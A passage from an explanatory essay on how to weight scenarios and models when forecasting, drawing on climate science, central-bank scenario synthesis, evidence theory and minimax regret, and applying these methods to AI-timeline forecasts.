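With a Monte Carlo model, the forecaster can estimate a likelihood from the share of draws in which the observation occurs. With a narrative scenario, she has to judge the likelihood herself, so the new weights still depend partly on judgement. She should write down the likelihoods before seeing the result, because afterwards she may persuade herself that her favourite scenario predicted it. She should also avoid counting the same evidence twice. A second, independent observation with the same likelihoods would raise the estimate from 33% to 42%, but two tests of similar skills on the same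 AI systems are not independent.

### Data that come too late

Early data may fit every scenario equally well. *A Review of Uncertainties in Global Temperature Projections over the Twenty-First Century* (Knutti, Allen and colleagues, 2008) found that projected warming over the first few decades is almost the same under all of the IPCC's emissions scenarios. Emissions start out similar, and part of the early warming is a delayed response to past emissions. An observation that is equally likely under every scenario doesn't change the weights, so twenty years of temperature records would barely change them, even though the scenarios lead to very different climates by 2100.

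The three growth curves for AI time horizons have the same problem. If the time horizon starts at 15 minutes in March 2025 and first doubles in 4.5 months, after 18 months it would be about 7 hours on the superexponential curve, 4 hours on the exponential and 3 hours on the subexponential. A measurement of 7 hours would fit the superexponential curve, but it would also fit an exponential curve with a doubling time of 3.7 months, which is well inside the 80% range of 2.5 to 9 months that Lifland and Jurkovic gave.

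Later data separate the curves much better. If AI reached Lifland's threshold within four years, the likelihoods of about 70%, 20% and 1% would move his weights from 45%, 45% and 10% to 78%, 22% and less than 1%. But by then the event he wanted to forecast would already have happened. Earlier events on which the scenarios disagree are more useful to a forecaster. In the climate case, warming depends on the greenhouse gases that have built up in the air, so annual emissions would show the world's path well before temperatures do.

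### When every model is wrong

Bayesian model averaging assumes that one of the listed models is true. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (2017) calls the method optimal if this assumption holds and the starting weights and input distributions are also right. But a forecaster can rarely know that the true model is on her list, and *Bayesian model selection in the M-open setting* (2020) calls the assumption "often strongly unrealistic".

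When the assumption fails, the weights can favour one model far too strongly. Suppose one model gives every new AI system an 80% chance of beating the record on some benchmark, and another gives it 20%. Over 20 systems, 12 beat the record and 8 don't. Each success multiplies the odds in favour of the first model by four, and each failure divides them by four, so the odds end up at 4⁴, or 256 to 1, if the models started with equal weights. The first model now has 99.6% of the weight, and the combined forecast is about 80%, although systems have beaten the record only 60% of the time. *Beyond Bayesian Model Averaging over Paths in Probabilistic Programs with Stochastic Support* (2023) cites theoretical and empirical results showing that weights concentrate on one model too readily, even when several models predict about equally well.

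Stacking instead chooses the weights by how well the mixture predicts, rather than how well each model predicts alone. In this example, it would give the models weights of two-thirds and one-third, for a forecast of 60%. Those weights are not the probabilities that each model is true. Choosing them requires a record of many similar cases, which forecasters have for benchmark results but not for the arrival of superintelligence.

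Averaging models can improve predictions even when all of them are wrong. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) accepts that economists' lists of candidate models rarely include the true one, but cites the view that an average tends to predict better than any single model chosen from the list. A mixture can approximate a process that none of its component models describes. The starting weights are harder to interpret, because the forecaster is dividing 100% among models she believes are all false.

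The weights also depend on how wide a range each model allows for its inputs. Suppose two models have the same equation, and the data show that time horizons double about three times a year. One model treats every rate from 1 to 5 as equally likely, and the other every rate from 1 to 41. Both ranges include the right rate, but the second model puts only a tenth as much probability near it, so equal weights become 91% for the first model and 9% for the second. That is fair if the ranges represent real beliefs, but the penalty is unintended if a modeller chose the wide range simply to be safe. In an example in *Bayesian Aggregation* (2019), widening an already vague input distribution cuts a model's posterior probability by a factor of about 10 or 100.

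A surprising observation should move weight to the catch-all scenario, but only if the forecaster has included one and estimated how likely the observation would be under it. Otherwise, updating moves weight to whichever scenario predicted the observation least badly.

### Weighting climate models by performance and independence

Climate scientists have much more data for setting weights than AI forecasters do. Dozens of climate models simulate the past as well as the future, and scientists can compare the simulated past with observations. *On constraining projections of future climate using observations and simulations* (2017) describes the usual procedure, in which researchers estimate weights from the historical period and apply them to the future.

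For a long time, most researchers simply gave each model one vote. Knutti, Sedláček and colleagues (2017), in *A climate model projection weighting scheme accounting for performance and interdependence*, argue that this "model democracy" assumes the models are independent, equally plausible and scattered around reality, with a spread that represents the real uncertainty. Strictly speaking, none of this is true. Many models share ideas or computer code, and some reproduce the present climate badly. Knutti and colleagues give model i this weight, before scaling the weights to total 100%:

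wᵢ = exp(−Dᵢ² / σ_D²) / [1 + Σ exp(−Sᵢⱼ² / σ_S²)]

Dᵢ is the distance between model i and the observations, and Sᵢⱼ is the distance between models i and j. The sum covers all models j other than i. The constants σ_D and σ_S determine how quickly the weight changes with distance.

The numerator gives more weight to models that perform better. A model at a distance of 2σ_D gets about one-twentieth of the weight of a model at σ_D. If the researchers doubled σ_D, the worse model would get nearly half the weight of the better one, so the weights depend heavily on this constant.

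The denominator prevents double counting. If a model resembles no other, the sum is close to zero and has almost no effect. If two models are identical, the denominator equals two for each of them, and each gets half the weight it would have had alone. The same formula would make the three variants of the fast scenario share one weight, without anyone grouping them by hand.

Arctic sea ice shows why a model's performance can matter. Some models simulate almost no September ice today, and others simulate more in 2100 than the Arctic has now. Knutti and colleagues compared the models with observations from 1980 to 2013 on average ice extent, its trend, and the average and variability of surface temperature. Under moderate emissions, the weighted models project nearly ice-free Septembers by 2100, with a 90% range of zero to about 4 million square kilometres. The range without weights was too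 wide to support any conclusion.

Brunner, Pendergrass and colleagues (2020), in *Reduced global warming from CMIP6 projections when weighting models by performance*, applied the method to global warming with 33 newer models. Under very high emissions, the weights lowered the average projected warming by the end of the century from 4.1 to 3.7°C and narrowed the 66% range by 13%. The average fell because some of the models that projected the most warming matched the past poorly.

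Nobody can check those projections until the end of the century, so the researchers used a "perfect model" test. They treated one older model as the real world, weighted the newer models by how well they matched its past, and compared the weighted projection with that model's future. They repeated this with 27 older models and found that weighting improved the projections by about 17% on average. They used similar tests to set σ_D, choosing the strongest weighting for which the 80% interval still contained the older model's future 80% of the time.

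The past warming trend was the best single predictor of future warming in these models, but Brunner and colleagues combined it with measures of temperature and air pressure. Runs of the same model from slightly different starting conditions gave trends almost as varied as those of different models, so a model could match the observed trend by luck. Adding the other measures made a lucky match less likely.

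Climate scientists still disagree about how much data should determine the weights. *ClimateBench v2.0* (2026) notes that equal weighting persists despite growing evidence against it, and that there is no consensus on how observations of the present climate should constrain projections more broadly. Knutti and colleagues explain part of the difficulty. A weather forecaster can check a model against thousands of past forecasts, but a climate model that reproduces today's rainfall may still be wrong about a much warmer world.

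### What AI forecasters can borrow

The independence weights are the easier part to apply to AI. Forecasters can often see that two timelines models share METR's data, an equation or an author, and they should group models more by these shared sources than by similar results. Knutti and colleagues acknowledge that two independent models may become alike because both are approaching the truth, and the formula would then penalise them unfairly. Similarity in the past can also mislead, since the exponential and superexponential curves nearly coincide at first but give very different forecasts for 2030.

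Performance weights are much harder to borrow. A climate model produces maps of temperature and pressure for every year since 1980, while an AI timelines model usually produces one curve, which its authors may have fitted to the same dozen or so data points they would use to judge it. *Estimating Climate Sensitivity Using Bayesian Model Averaging for CMIP Models* (2026) avoids part of this problem by testing its weights on data left out of the fitting. An AI forecaster could likewise fit each growth curve to time horizons up to the end of 2024 and score it on those measured since. This would catch a curve that fits the past only because it is flexible, but it wouldn't show what happens once AI does most AI research, because there are no data from that period.

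Forecasters could easily copy the perfect-model test. They could generate artificial time horizons from one AI model, use the first few years to weight the other models, and check whether the weights improve the forecast for later years. If the weights don't help when the "truth" comes from a model of the same general kind, they are unlikely to help with the real future.

Climate scientists also limit what they use data to weight. Brunner and colleagues weighted the climate models separately for high and low emissions, but gave no weights to the emissions scenarios themselves, which depend on human choices. AI scenarios often mix technical questions with such choices. Data on time horizons may eventually help to choose between growth curves, but they provide almost no evidence about whether governments will restrict the largest training runs.

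### Fitting scenarios to a reference distribution

Central banks have tried to get scenario weights from a forecast that someone else has already made. The staff of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, give its interest-rate committee a briefing called the Tealbook. It describes scenarios such as a recession caused by a financial crisis, with no probabilities, and separately gives a probability distribution for economic growth, with no stories. A committee member who asks how likely the financial recession is will find no answer in either. Adrian, Giannone and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario Synthesis and Macroeconomic Risk*, connect the two in five steps:

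1. Choose a reference distribution for the outcome, such as next year's growth. It should cover all possible futures and can come from a statistical model. A common type, Growth-at-Risk, estimates how the whole distribution of growth changes with financial conditions.
2. Give each scenario its own distribution. If the staff have published only a central figure, adjust the distribution of their main forecast, the baseline, until its median matches that figure.
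3. Combine the baseline and the scenarios in a mixture, with weights that total 100%.
4. Choose the weights that make the mixture as hard as possible to tell apart from the reference.
5. Measure the mismatch that remains.

For the fourth step, imagine that a coin toss decides whether to draw a growth figure from the mixture, f, or from the reference, p. An observer sees only the figure and works out the probability that it came from each. The expected misclassification rate is the average probability she gives to the wrong one:

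π = ∫ f(y) p(y) / [f(y) + p(y)] dy

π is 0.5 if the two distributions are identical, because she can only guess, and zero if they don't overlap at all. The researchers also add a small penalty for weights near zero. Without it, a tiny change in the inputs could move all the weight from one scenario to a nearly identical one.

The remaining mismatch is 0.5 − π. Suppose 20% of the reference lies in outcomes that no scenario allows, and the mixture matches the shape of the rest perfectly. Then π is 0.444 and the mismatch is 0.056. Adrian and colleagues also report a more readable measure, the effective sample size, which is 80% in this example. Its shortfall from 100% equals the 20% that the scenarios miss. In real cases, the shortfall also reflects differences in shape, so it isn't the probability that something outside the scenarios will happen.

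### The scenarios of December 2007

*Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy* (Adrian, Luciani and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to the Federal Reserve's scenarios from December 2007, the month a severe American recession began. It compares two references from that time. The distribution from staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, who were worried about credit markets, implied a 25% chance that the economy would shrink in 2008, while a survey of professional forecasters implied 7%.

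| Scenario | Growth in 2008 | Weight, New York reference | Weight, survey reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.3% | 23.8% | 31.3% |
| Greater housing correction | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Credit crunch | −0.4% | 23.8% | 1.3% |
| Stronger domestic demand | 1.7% | 23.8% | 31.3% |
| More room to grow | 1.9% | 23.8% | 31.3% |
| Greater cost pressure | 1.2% | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| Market-based interest rate | 1.6% | 2.7% | 3.1% |
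| Remaining mismatch | | 30.7% | 25.5% |

The credit crunch has a weight of 24% with one reference and 1% with the other, even though the scenarios are the same. The scenarios were not severe enough to match the New York distribution and not optimistic enough to match the survey. The mismatch with the survey is smaller because the survey gave little probability to the bad outcomes that the scenarios failed to cover, so the closer match doesn't make the survey the better forecast.

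The repeated figures in the table come from a rule that no alternative may outweigh the baseline. Three alternatives have reached that limit, so their weights reflect the rule as well as the fit. "More room to grow" on its own matches the survey better than the whole mixture does, with a mismatch of 16.8% instead of 25.5%, so some of the apparent gap in the scenario set is due to the rule.

The 2025 paper used a different reference for the same month, one that the New York bank calculated years later, and added an artificial "backstop" scenario. The backstop is a very wide distribution with no story, meant to cover outcomes that the other scenarios miss. It received 27% of the weight and the credit crunch only 8%, and the set was still about 28–29% incomplete. For December 2018, a calmer time, the backstop received 8% and the set was about 9% incomplete. A heavy weight on the backstop is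 a sign that the staff need more extreme scenarios.

### Why the weights are not probabilities

The 2026 paper warns that its weights are "not generally interpretable as subjective or data-based probabilities" that the scenarios will occur. A high weight means that a scenario helps reproduce the reference better than the others on the list do. The housing scenario has a weight below 1% because its growth forecast was so close to the baseline that it added almost nothing to the mixture. The low weight doesn't mean that housing risks were small.

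The December 2018 results also show this. A scenario of slower growth abroad had a weight of 17% when Adrian and colleagues matched only economic growth, but 38% when they matched growth and inflation together. The chance of a foreign slowdown can't depend on which American statistics an analyst uses.

The weights are probabilities only if the scenarios have no overlaps or gaps, which any weighted sum of probabilities requires, and come from the same model as the reference. The Federal Reserve's scenarios for 2018 came from several models, and most AI scenario sets would fail both conditions. Even so, the paper's own summary for 2018 refers to the weight on the baseline "materializing", which most readers would take as a probability.

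A forecaster normally uses the weights in a weighted sum to find the overall probability, but Scenario Synthesis starts with the overall distribution and works back to the weights. To use it to estimate the chance of an AI milestone by 2030, she would need a reference distribution that already gives that chance.

A single number from the reference would not determine the weights either. Suppose the reference gives the milestone a 33% chance. Weights of 32%, 53% and 15% on fast, middle and slow progress reproduce that figure, but so do weights of 51%, 0% and 49%. To tell these sets apart, she would need the whole distribution of dates and scenarios whose distributions clearly differ.

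### What could serve as a reference for AI?

Adrian and colleagues allow any distribution that the user considers a good overall forecast, including a survey or a considered judgement. For AI, Karger and colleagues' survey is an obvious candidate because they asked for growth forecasts both overall and under each scenario. But the same people gave both sets of forecasts, so fitting weights to them would mostly repeat the earlier test of whether their answers were consistent, and almost any sensible weights would pass that test.

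A statistical model of economic growth would be more independent. But its data come from a period when AI had little effect on the economy, so it would give almost no weight to a scenario of explosive growth. Adrian and colleagues treat a result like this as a sign that the reference leaves out the risk, not that the scenario is implausible. The forecaster would have to widen the distribution by judgement, and that judgement would largely determine the scenario's weight.

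She could also extrapolate time horizons and set the width of the distribution from the errors of past extrapolations. Time horizons are more closely related to AI progress than economic growth is, and she could update the extrapolation with each new AI system. But the series began only in 2019, so it offers few independent tests of a forecast three or four years ahead, whereas the American survey of professional forecasters has run since 1968.

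When people disagree about the reference, Adrian and colleagues recommend repeating the calculation with each one and reporting the range of weights. For the credit crunch, that range was 1% to 24%, and for AI it could easily be wider. The method is more useful for checking a set of AI scenarios than for weighting it. If a survey gives a 15% chance that AI progress nearly stops before 2030, and even the slowest scenario assumes substantial progress, the set is missing a scenario, whatever weights the others receive.

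## When is a range of probabilities better than a single one?

A forecaster who can't settle on one set of weights may still be able to rule out many others. Take the example in which the chance of the milestone is 60% under fast progress, 25% under middle progress and 5% under slow progress. Suppose she is confident only that fast progress deserves between 10% and 40% of the weight and slow progress between 20% and 60%, with the remainder on middle progress. If f is the weight on fast progress and s the weight on slow progress, the chance of the milestone is

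0.60f + 0.25(1 − f − s) + 0.05s = 0.25 + 0.35f − 0.20s

This rises with f and falls with s, so the extreme results come from the ends of her ranges:

| | Fast | Middle | Slow | Chance of the milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 10% | 30% | 60% | 16.5% |
| Highest | 40% | 40% | 20% | 35% |

She can report a range of about 17% to 35% without claiming that any part of it is more likely than another. If she also gave ranges for the conditional forecasts, say 50–70%, 15–35% and 2–10%, her overall range would widen to 11–44%.

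Whether such a range is useful depends on the decision. If a company would buy backup systems at any chance above 10%, every set of weights she considers reasonable leads to the same choice, so nobody needs to argue about the weights. If the company's threshold is 25%, some of those sets favor buying and others don't. She can then start by studying the weight on fast progress, because uncertainty about it accounts for 10.5 of the range's 18.5 percentage points, while uncertainty about slow progress accounts for the other 8.

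New evidence moves the range but may not narrow it. Suppose AI systems pass the test from the earlier example, which they had a 60% chance of passing under fast progress, 30% under middle progress and 10% under slow progress. Updating every allowed set of weights with Bayes' rule gives a range of 29% to 49%, which is slightly wider than before.

### Why random weights give a different answer

The forecaster could instead have the computer draw weights at random within her limits. If every allowed combination is equally likely, 90% of the draws give a chance of the milestone between 19% and 32%, and only about 2% give one above 33%. High results are rare because they require both a high weight on fast progress and a low one on slow progress. But the forecaster never said this combination was improbable. Its improbability comes from treating all the combinations as equally likely, which is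 the principle of insufficient reason again, applied to weights instead of scenarios.

Drawing the weights at random still gives her a single probability of the milestone if she believes the distribution she draws them from. That probability is the mean of the draws, 26%, the same result as one calculation with the average weights of 25%, 35% and 40%.

If a forecaster draws the three scenario weights at random without any limits, each weight averages one-third, so the mean is the same 30% that equal weights give. The spread of the draws is no more trustworthy, because it depends on how finely she divides the scenarios. With three scenarios, the standard deviation is about 11 percentage points. Splitting each scenario into ten near-identical variants would cut that to 4 points, although she would know no more than before. Random weights can still show how easily a conclusion changes, provided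 she presents the result as a sensitivity test and not as a probability interval.

### Evidence for, evidence against and ignorance

Bounds on weights still require the forecaster to express her uncertainty as probabilities. Evidence theory, also called Dempster–Shafer theory, separates what the evidence supports from what nobody knows. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) recommends this theory for AI risks, where he thinks ignorance matters far more than randomness.

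His main example is a die with three visible sides. One has a star, two are blank, and the other three are hidden. Someone can give three reasonable answers about the chance of rolling a star:

- **Belief** is the strength of the evidence in favour. One side out of six definitely has a star, so it is 1/6, or 17%.
- **Plausibility** is what remains after removing the evidence against. Two sides are definitely blank, so it is 4/6, or 67%.
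- **Probability** can be estimated from the visible sides. One of the three has a star, which gives 1/3, or 33%.

Lohn writes the evidence as a triplet [C, N, I], where C is certainty that a catastrophe will happen, N is certainty that it won't, and I is ignorance. The three numbers add up to one. Belief is C, and Plausibility is C + I. For the die, with a star in place of a catastrophe, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. He converts a triplet to a probability with

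p = C / (C + N)

Two very different states of knowledge can then give the same 25%:

| Triplet | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |

An expert who gives the triplet [0.25, 0.75, 0] claims to know everything relevant, while one who gives [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] has seen almost no evidence either way. A government would have much more reason to pay for research before acting on the second expert's 25%.

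The match between the two depends on the conversion formula, which assumes that the unknown part resembles the known part. That is a natural guess for a die with half its sides showing, but for the triplet with 99.6% ignorance, it means extrapolating from the remaining 0.4%. Splitting the ignorance equally between the two outcomes instead gives 42% for the die and 49.9% for this triplet. Evidence theory records ignorance more clearly than a single probability does, but anyone who wants a single probability still has to assume something about what they don't know.

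Lohn applies the triplets to a study in which a group of sceptics gave AI-caused extinction by 2100 a probability of 0.1% and a concerned group gave it 25%. Triplets of [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998], respectively, would produce those numbers. Both groups would then see equally little evidence for extinction and disagree only about the evidence against it. This is mathematically possible, but Lohn doubts that it describes the real groups. The concerned group argued that more intelligent species had driven others extinct, while the sceptics argued that sweeping changes tend to be slow, so they probably differed on both kinds of evidence.

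He suggests that policymakers keep asking experts for probabilities but also ask how strong the evidence is for the outcome and how strong it is against it. A high Plausibility can't justify a policy by itself, because almost anything is plausible when people know very little. In the triplet where catastrophe has a Plausibility of 99.7%, no catastrophe has a Plausibility of 99.9%.

### When the sources conflict

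The choice of method matters even more when an analyst combines experts. In Lohn's example, two experts are 15% and 20% confident of a catastrophe. The analyst must first decide what the other 85% and 80% mean. If they are ignorance, neither expert has any evidence against a catastrophe, and the combined Belief is 32%. If they are certainty that no catastrophe will happen, the experts partly contradict each other. The case in which one is right about a catastrophe and the other is right that there won't be one is impossible, and its share of the total is

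0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.29

Dempster's rule discards this conflict and scales up the rest. The share where both experts predict a catastrophe is 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03, so the combined Belief is 0.03 / 0.71 = 4.2%. Plausibility is also 4.2%, because no ignorance remains. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance instead, which gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%.

Dempster's result is lower than either expert's estimate because the rule treats both as independent evidence against a catastrophe. Bayes' rule gives the same 4.2% if both experts started at 50%. But if they had started at 10%, their estimates of 15% and 20% would both be evidence for a catastrophe, and the combined probability would be 28%. Neither rule suits experts who have read the same articles, since their evidence is not independent. Lohn uses a version of logarithmic pooling for such experts.

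The standard objection to Dempster's rule comes from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh. In the version in *Zadeh Example*, a guide to software for these calculations, one doctor gives a patient a 99% chance of meningitis and a 1% chance of a brain tumour. Another gives a 99% chance of concussion and a 1% chance of a tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis both consider possible. Dempster's rule discards the conflicting judgments, so the tumour becomes certain even though both doctors thought it very unlikely. The same would happen if one AI expert gave 99% to fast progress, another gave 99% to slow progress, and each gave the remaining 1% to middle progress.

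Much of the problem comes from the inputs. Each doctor gave the other's diagnosis no chance, so multiplying their probabilities in the ordinary way would also make the tumour certain. If the analyst treats each doctor as only 90% reliable and counts the other 10% as ignorance, Dempster's rule gives the tumour a Belief of about 1%, and meningitis and concussion about 47% each. Still, an analyst should be wary of the rule, because it can turn 1% into certainty when the inputs don't allow for mistakes.

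Lohn calls the variety of rules and their sometimes strange results "an important shortcoming", and says no technique is always best. Experts may find Belief and Plausibility as hard to estimate as probability, and they have had less practice with them. He also warns that when experts conflict, Belief and Plausibility aren't always lower and upper bounds on the probability. The 17–35% range from the milestone example doesn't have this problem, because each end is an ordinary weighted sum. Evidence theory seems more useful for finding out why two experts disagree than for producing one figure from their answers.

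### Testing a plan against many futures

A policymaker may not even need a range of probabilities. Robust decision making starts with a plan and looks for the conditions in which the plan fails. Lempert and his colleagues suggested this approach in the climate dispute over probabilities. According to *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert 2025), the method aims to improve decisions rather than predictions.

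Suppose a government wants to test a retraining programme for office workers who lose their jobs to AI. Its analysts define success, for example as finding most of these workers a job within two years, and list the uncertainties that could affect it. They then run a simple model on 10,000 combinations of those uncertainties, and the programme fails in 1,800 of them.

As with Ross's simulations, that share is not a probability. The analysts look for what the failures have in common. Perhaps 1,500 of them combine rapid automation with slow growth in new kinds of work, while only 100 of the successes do. That combination is a scenario that matters for this decision, and the officials can revise the programme to cope with it. They might add a reserve fund, to be released if job losses pass a certain level. The analysts then test the revised programme in the same way.

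The reserve fund costs money, so officials still have to judge whether rapid automation with few new jobs is likely enough to justify the expense.

### Minimax regret

Minimax regret is a more mechanical way to choose without weights. A choice's regret in a scenario is how much worse it turns out than the best available choice would have. The decision-maker finds each choice's largest regret across the scenarios and picks the choice for which it is smallest. *Addressing Partial Identification in Climate Modeling and Policy Analysis* (Manski, Sanstad and DeCanio, 2021) proposes this method for climate policy so that planners don't have to weight the forecasts of competing models.

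In the next example, a government chooses how much to prepare for advanced AI. The figures are invented and show total costs, including damage, in billions of dollars, with the regret in brackets.

| Choice | Fast | Middle | Slow | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 100 (70) | 30 (10) | 0 (0) | 70 |
| Prepare partly | 45 (15) | 20 (0) | 10 (10) | 15 |
| Prepare fully | 30 (0) | 30 (10) | 30 (30) | 30 |

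Minimax regret favours partial preparation, which has a largest regret of $15 billion. Maximin, a more cautious rule, ranks choices only by their worst result. It favours full preparation, which never costs more than $30 billion, even though that money is wasted if progress is slow.

Splitting the fast scenario into three identical variants would change a forecast that weights every scenario equally, but not the minimax-regret choice. Adding an extreme scenario can change that choice, however improbable the scenario is, so someone has to decide which scenarios are likely enough to include.

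Adding an option nobody wants can also change the recommended choice. Suppose the government could ban advanced AI, at a cost of $5 billion under fast progress, $60 billion under middle progress and $80 billion under slow progress. The lowest cost under fast progress is now $5 billion instead of $30 billion, so partial preparation has a regret of $40 billion there. Full preparation's largest regret is still $30 billion, so it becomes the recommended choice. The ban's largest regret is $80 billion, so it is not recommended. It is hard to see why the option of a ban that would be rejected should make full preparation better than partial preparation.

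### A test on bank lending

*Modelling Robust Lending Decisions under Climate Scenario Ambiguity* (Palaisti, 2026) applies minimax regret to four climate scenarios from a network of central banks, which doesn't assign them probabilities. The study divides a hypothetical new lending budget among 16 American industries, with at most 12.5% for any one industry. In each scenario, the best choice is to lend the maximum to the eight industries with the best scores.

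When the score is the expected loss from borrowers who default, the scenarios differ only in the eighth industry, which is entertainment and recreation in two of them and the car industry in the other two. Minimax regret splits the last 12.5% of the lending between these industries. Compared with equal scenario weights, this cuts the largest regret by 29.1%, but the saving is only about $280,000 on $100 billion of lending. It also raises the average regret across the four scenarios by roughly 30%, so a bank that thought the scenarios equally likely would do better with equal weights.

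When the score also counts estimated interest earned, the largest regret falls by 69.1%. The reduction depends heavily on the lending limit. It drops to 24.8% when each industry can receive up to 15% of the budget, and to 2.5% when the limit is 25%. When the limit is 10% or lower, every rule gives essentially the same portfolio. Palaisti concludes that minimax regret helps only when the scenarios rank the industries differently near the cut-off.

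The study includes a test with 2,000 random sets of weights, which apply to economic sectors rather than scenarios. These weights are needed because the lending data and the climate model classify industries differently. Transport services, for example, correspond to four sectors in the climate model: land, water and air transport, and warehousing. The main calculation gives each of these a weight of 25%. In the test, Palaisti drew the weights at random for every industry that covers several sectors, with all combinations that total 100% equally likely. Each set stayed the same across all four scenarios.

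The median reduction in the largest regret was 69.6% with the score that includes interest, and 90% of the draws fell between 62.9% and 72.2%. With expected loss alone, the median was 28.9%, but 90% of the draws fell between 2.7% and 34.4%. The reduction measured by expected loss alone could therefore almost disappear under another reasonable match between the two classifications. The test can't show what would happen if some scenarios were more likely than others.

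### Should the weights be stated anyway?

The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) advises governments to treat AGI forecasts as "scenario-structuring tools, not point estimates to optimize around". It compares AGI to a war over Taiwan, which military planners prepare for even though they may disagree about its probability. Language models wrote most of the report's first draft, and the human researchers directed, checked and revised it.

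The main reason for this advice is that nobody can check how accurate AGI forecasters are, because AGI has not arrived. People with similar training who look at the same data also reach very different conclusions. Sarma and colleagues recommend starting with investments that would be useful whether transformative AI comes in 2030 or 2050, such as staff who can evaluate AI systems. For policies that make sense only on certain timelines, governments should say which timeline they are assuming and what evidence would make them reconsider.

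They also describe the argument that preparing too little does more harm than preparing too much, because unprepared governments might face dangerous AI without safeguards, while early preparation would at worst produce useful expertise too soon. But early regulation can burden small companies and discourage research, and these harms are harder to see. They warn that, taken to extremes, the argument could justify almost any amount of spending on precautions.

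That warning shows the limit of robustness, because a government with a fixed budget must still choose. A Bayesian would reply that any such choice implies some weights, so the government should state them. In the table of costs, if middle progress has a weight of 30%, partial preparation is the cheapest option on average only when fast progress has a weight between about 6% and 49%. Below that range it would be cheaper to wait, and above it to prepare fully. A minister who chooses partial preparation is therefore acting as if the weight were in that range, and if she says so, critics can ask whether she believes it.

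Stating the weights also helps keep separate decisions consistent. Suppose one department uses the top of the 17–35% range and pays $30 for a contract worth $100 if the milestone is reached. Another uses the bottom and sells an identical contract for $20. Each price looks reasonable alone, but together the departments lose $10 whether or not the milestone is reached.

Forethought's *Broad Timelines* is close to the Bayesian approach. It rejects single dates as firmly as RAND does, but recommends stating one broad probability distribution and planning for all of it. Its distribution for transformative AI has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years. That interval is a range of dates rather than a range of probabilities, because the distribution gives one probability for each date.

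Those probabilities can settle practical questions. According to the essay, a book takes about five years to have much effect, and there is about a one-in-five chance that transformative AI will arrive before then. If the book would be useless in that case, it is worth writing only if it would otherwise be at least 1.25 times as valuable as the best short-term project. A list of scenarios without probabilities can't provide that figure. Forethought also recommends that governments give early arrival somewhat more attention than its probability justifies, because the world would be least prepared for it.

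The Bayesian argument shows that decisions can be described with weights, but not that a forecaster has good grounds for any particular set. In the preparation example, she doesn't need to choose a set, because partial preparation has the lowest average cost for all weights within her original limits, 10–40% for fast progress and 20–60% for slow. If another choice had a lower average cost for some of those weights, she would have to pick a single set or use a rule such as minimax regret. She should then publish the range as well, so that readers can see how much the decision depends on her judgement.

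## How have these estimates compared with events?

A forecaster can test her probabilities against events once the outcomes of enough of her forecasts are known. She is well calibrated if the things she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and if her 80% intervals contain the outcome about 80% of the time. Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who gives a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

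Proper scoring rules reward both calibration and useful detail. A rule is proper if a forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting what she really believes. The Brier score, for yes-or-no questions, is the squared difference between her probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 or 0. Lower is better. If she believes 30% and reports p, her expected score is

0.3(1 − p)² + 0.7p²

This is lowest at p = 0.3, where it equals 0.21. Reporting 50% would give 0.25, and reporting 0% would give 0.30.

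A common proper score for an 80% interval is its width plus ten times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it. Suppose one forecaster says 14 to 74 months and another says 20 to 51. If the milestone comes after 40 months, they score 60 and 31, so the narrower interval does better. If it comes after 60 months, the first still scores 60, but the second scores 31 + 10 × 9 = 121.

One outcome is very weak evidence of how well someone made an interval. A well-calibrated forecaster's 80% intervals contain the outcome 80% of the time. If an overconfident forecaster's "80%" intervals contain it half the time, a single hit favours good calibration over overconfidence by only 1.6 to 1. Eight hits in ten independent forecasts would favour good calibration by about 7 to 1.

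Forecasts of the largest AI milestones have not yet been tested against events. In December 2025, Lifland's 80% interval for an Automated Coder ran from mid-2027 to 2085, according to the AI Futures Project. If no Automated Coder arrives, it will take until 2085 to show that the interval missed. The available evidence comes from shorter-term forecasts and the early stages of long-term ones.

### Warming since 1990

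Wigley and Raper also projected warming between 1990 and 2030, giving an interval of 0.5 to 1.2°C and a median of 0.8°C. Since 1990, the world has warmed by about 0.2 to 0.25°C per decade, or roughly 0.7 to 0.9°C by 2025. If that rate continues, warming will reach 0.8 to 1.0°C by 2030, well inside the interval and at or a little above the median. The trend is a fairer comparison than any single year because their model doesn't simulate year-to-year variation, and one hot year can add a tenth of a degree or more.

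This is a good result for the climate model, but it was not hard to achieve. Wigley and Raper pointed out that their median rate, 0.20°C per decade, was about the rate of the previous 25 years. Simply extending that trend in 2001 would also have given about 0.8°C.

The match provides even less evidence about the equal weights on the 35 emissions scenarios, because the scenarios produce very similar warming until the 2030s. Suppose equal weights predict 0.80°C by 2030, weights that favour high emissions predict 0.83°C, and both forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.2°C. An observed 0.9°C would be only about 1.07 times as likely under the second set of weights as under the first.

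The projection also leaves out climate policy, which many governments have since adopted. This makes little difference by 2030 but could make a large one by 2100. In that case, warming below the interval of 1.7 to 4.9°C would not show that the interval was wrong, because the projection can be scored only if there is no climate policy.

### Grading AI 2027

AI 2027 contains many dated predictions, and two of its authors, Lifland and Kokotajlo, graded those for 2025 in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). For each quantity they estimated how fast the world was moving compared with the story. A pace of 100% means that it is on schedule, and 50% means half as fast. Their overall grade was about 65%. These are some of the results:

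| Quantity | AI 2027 | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue in late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company reaches a valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

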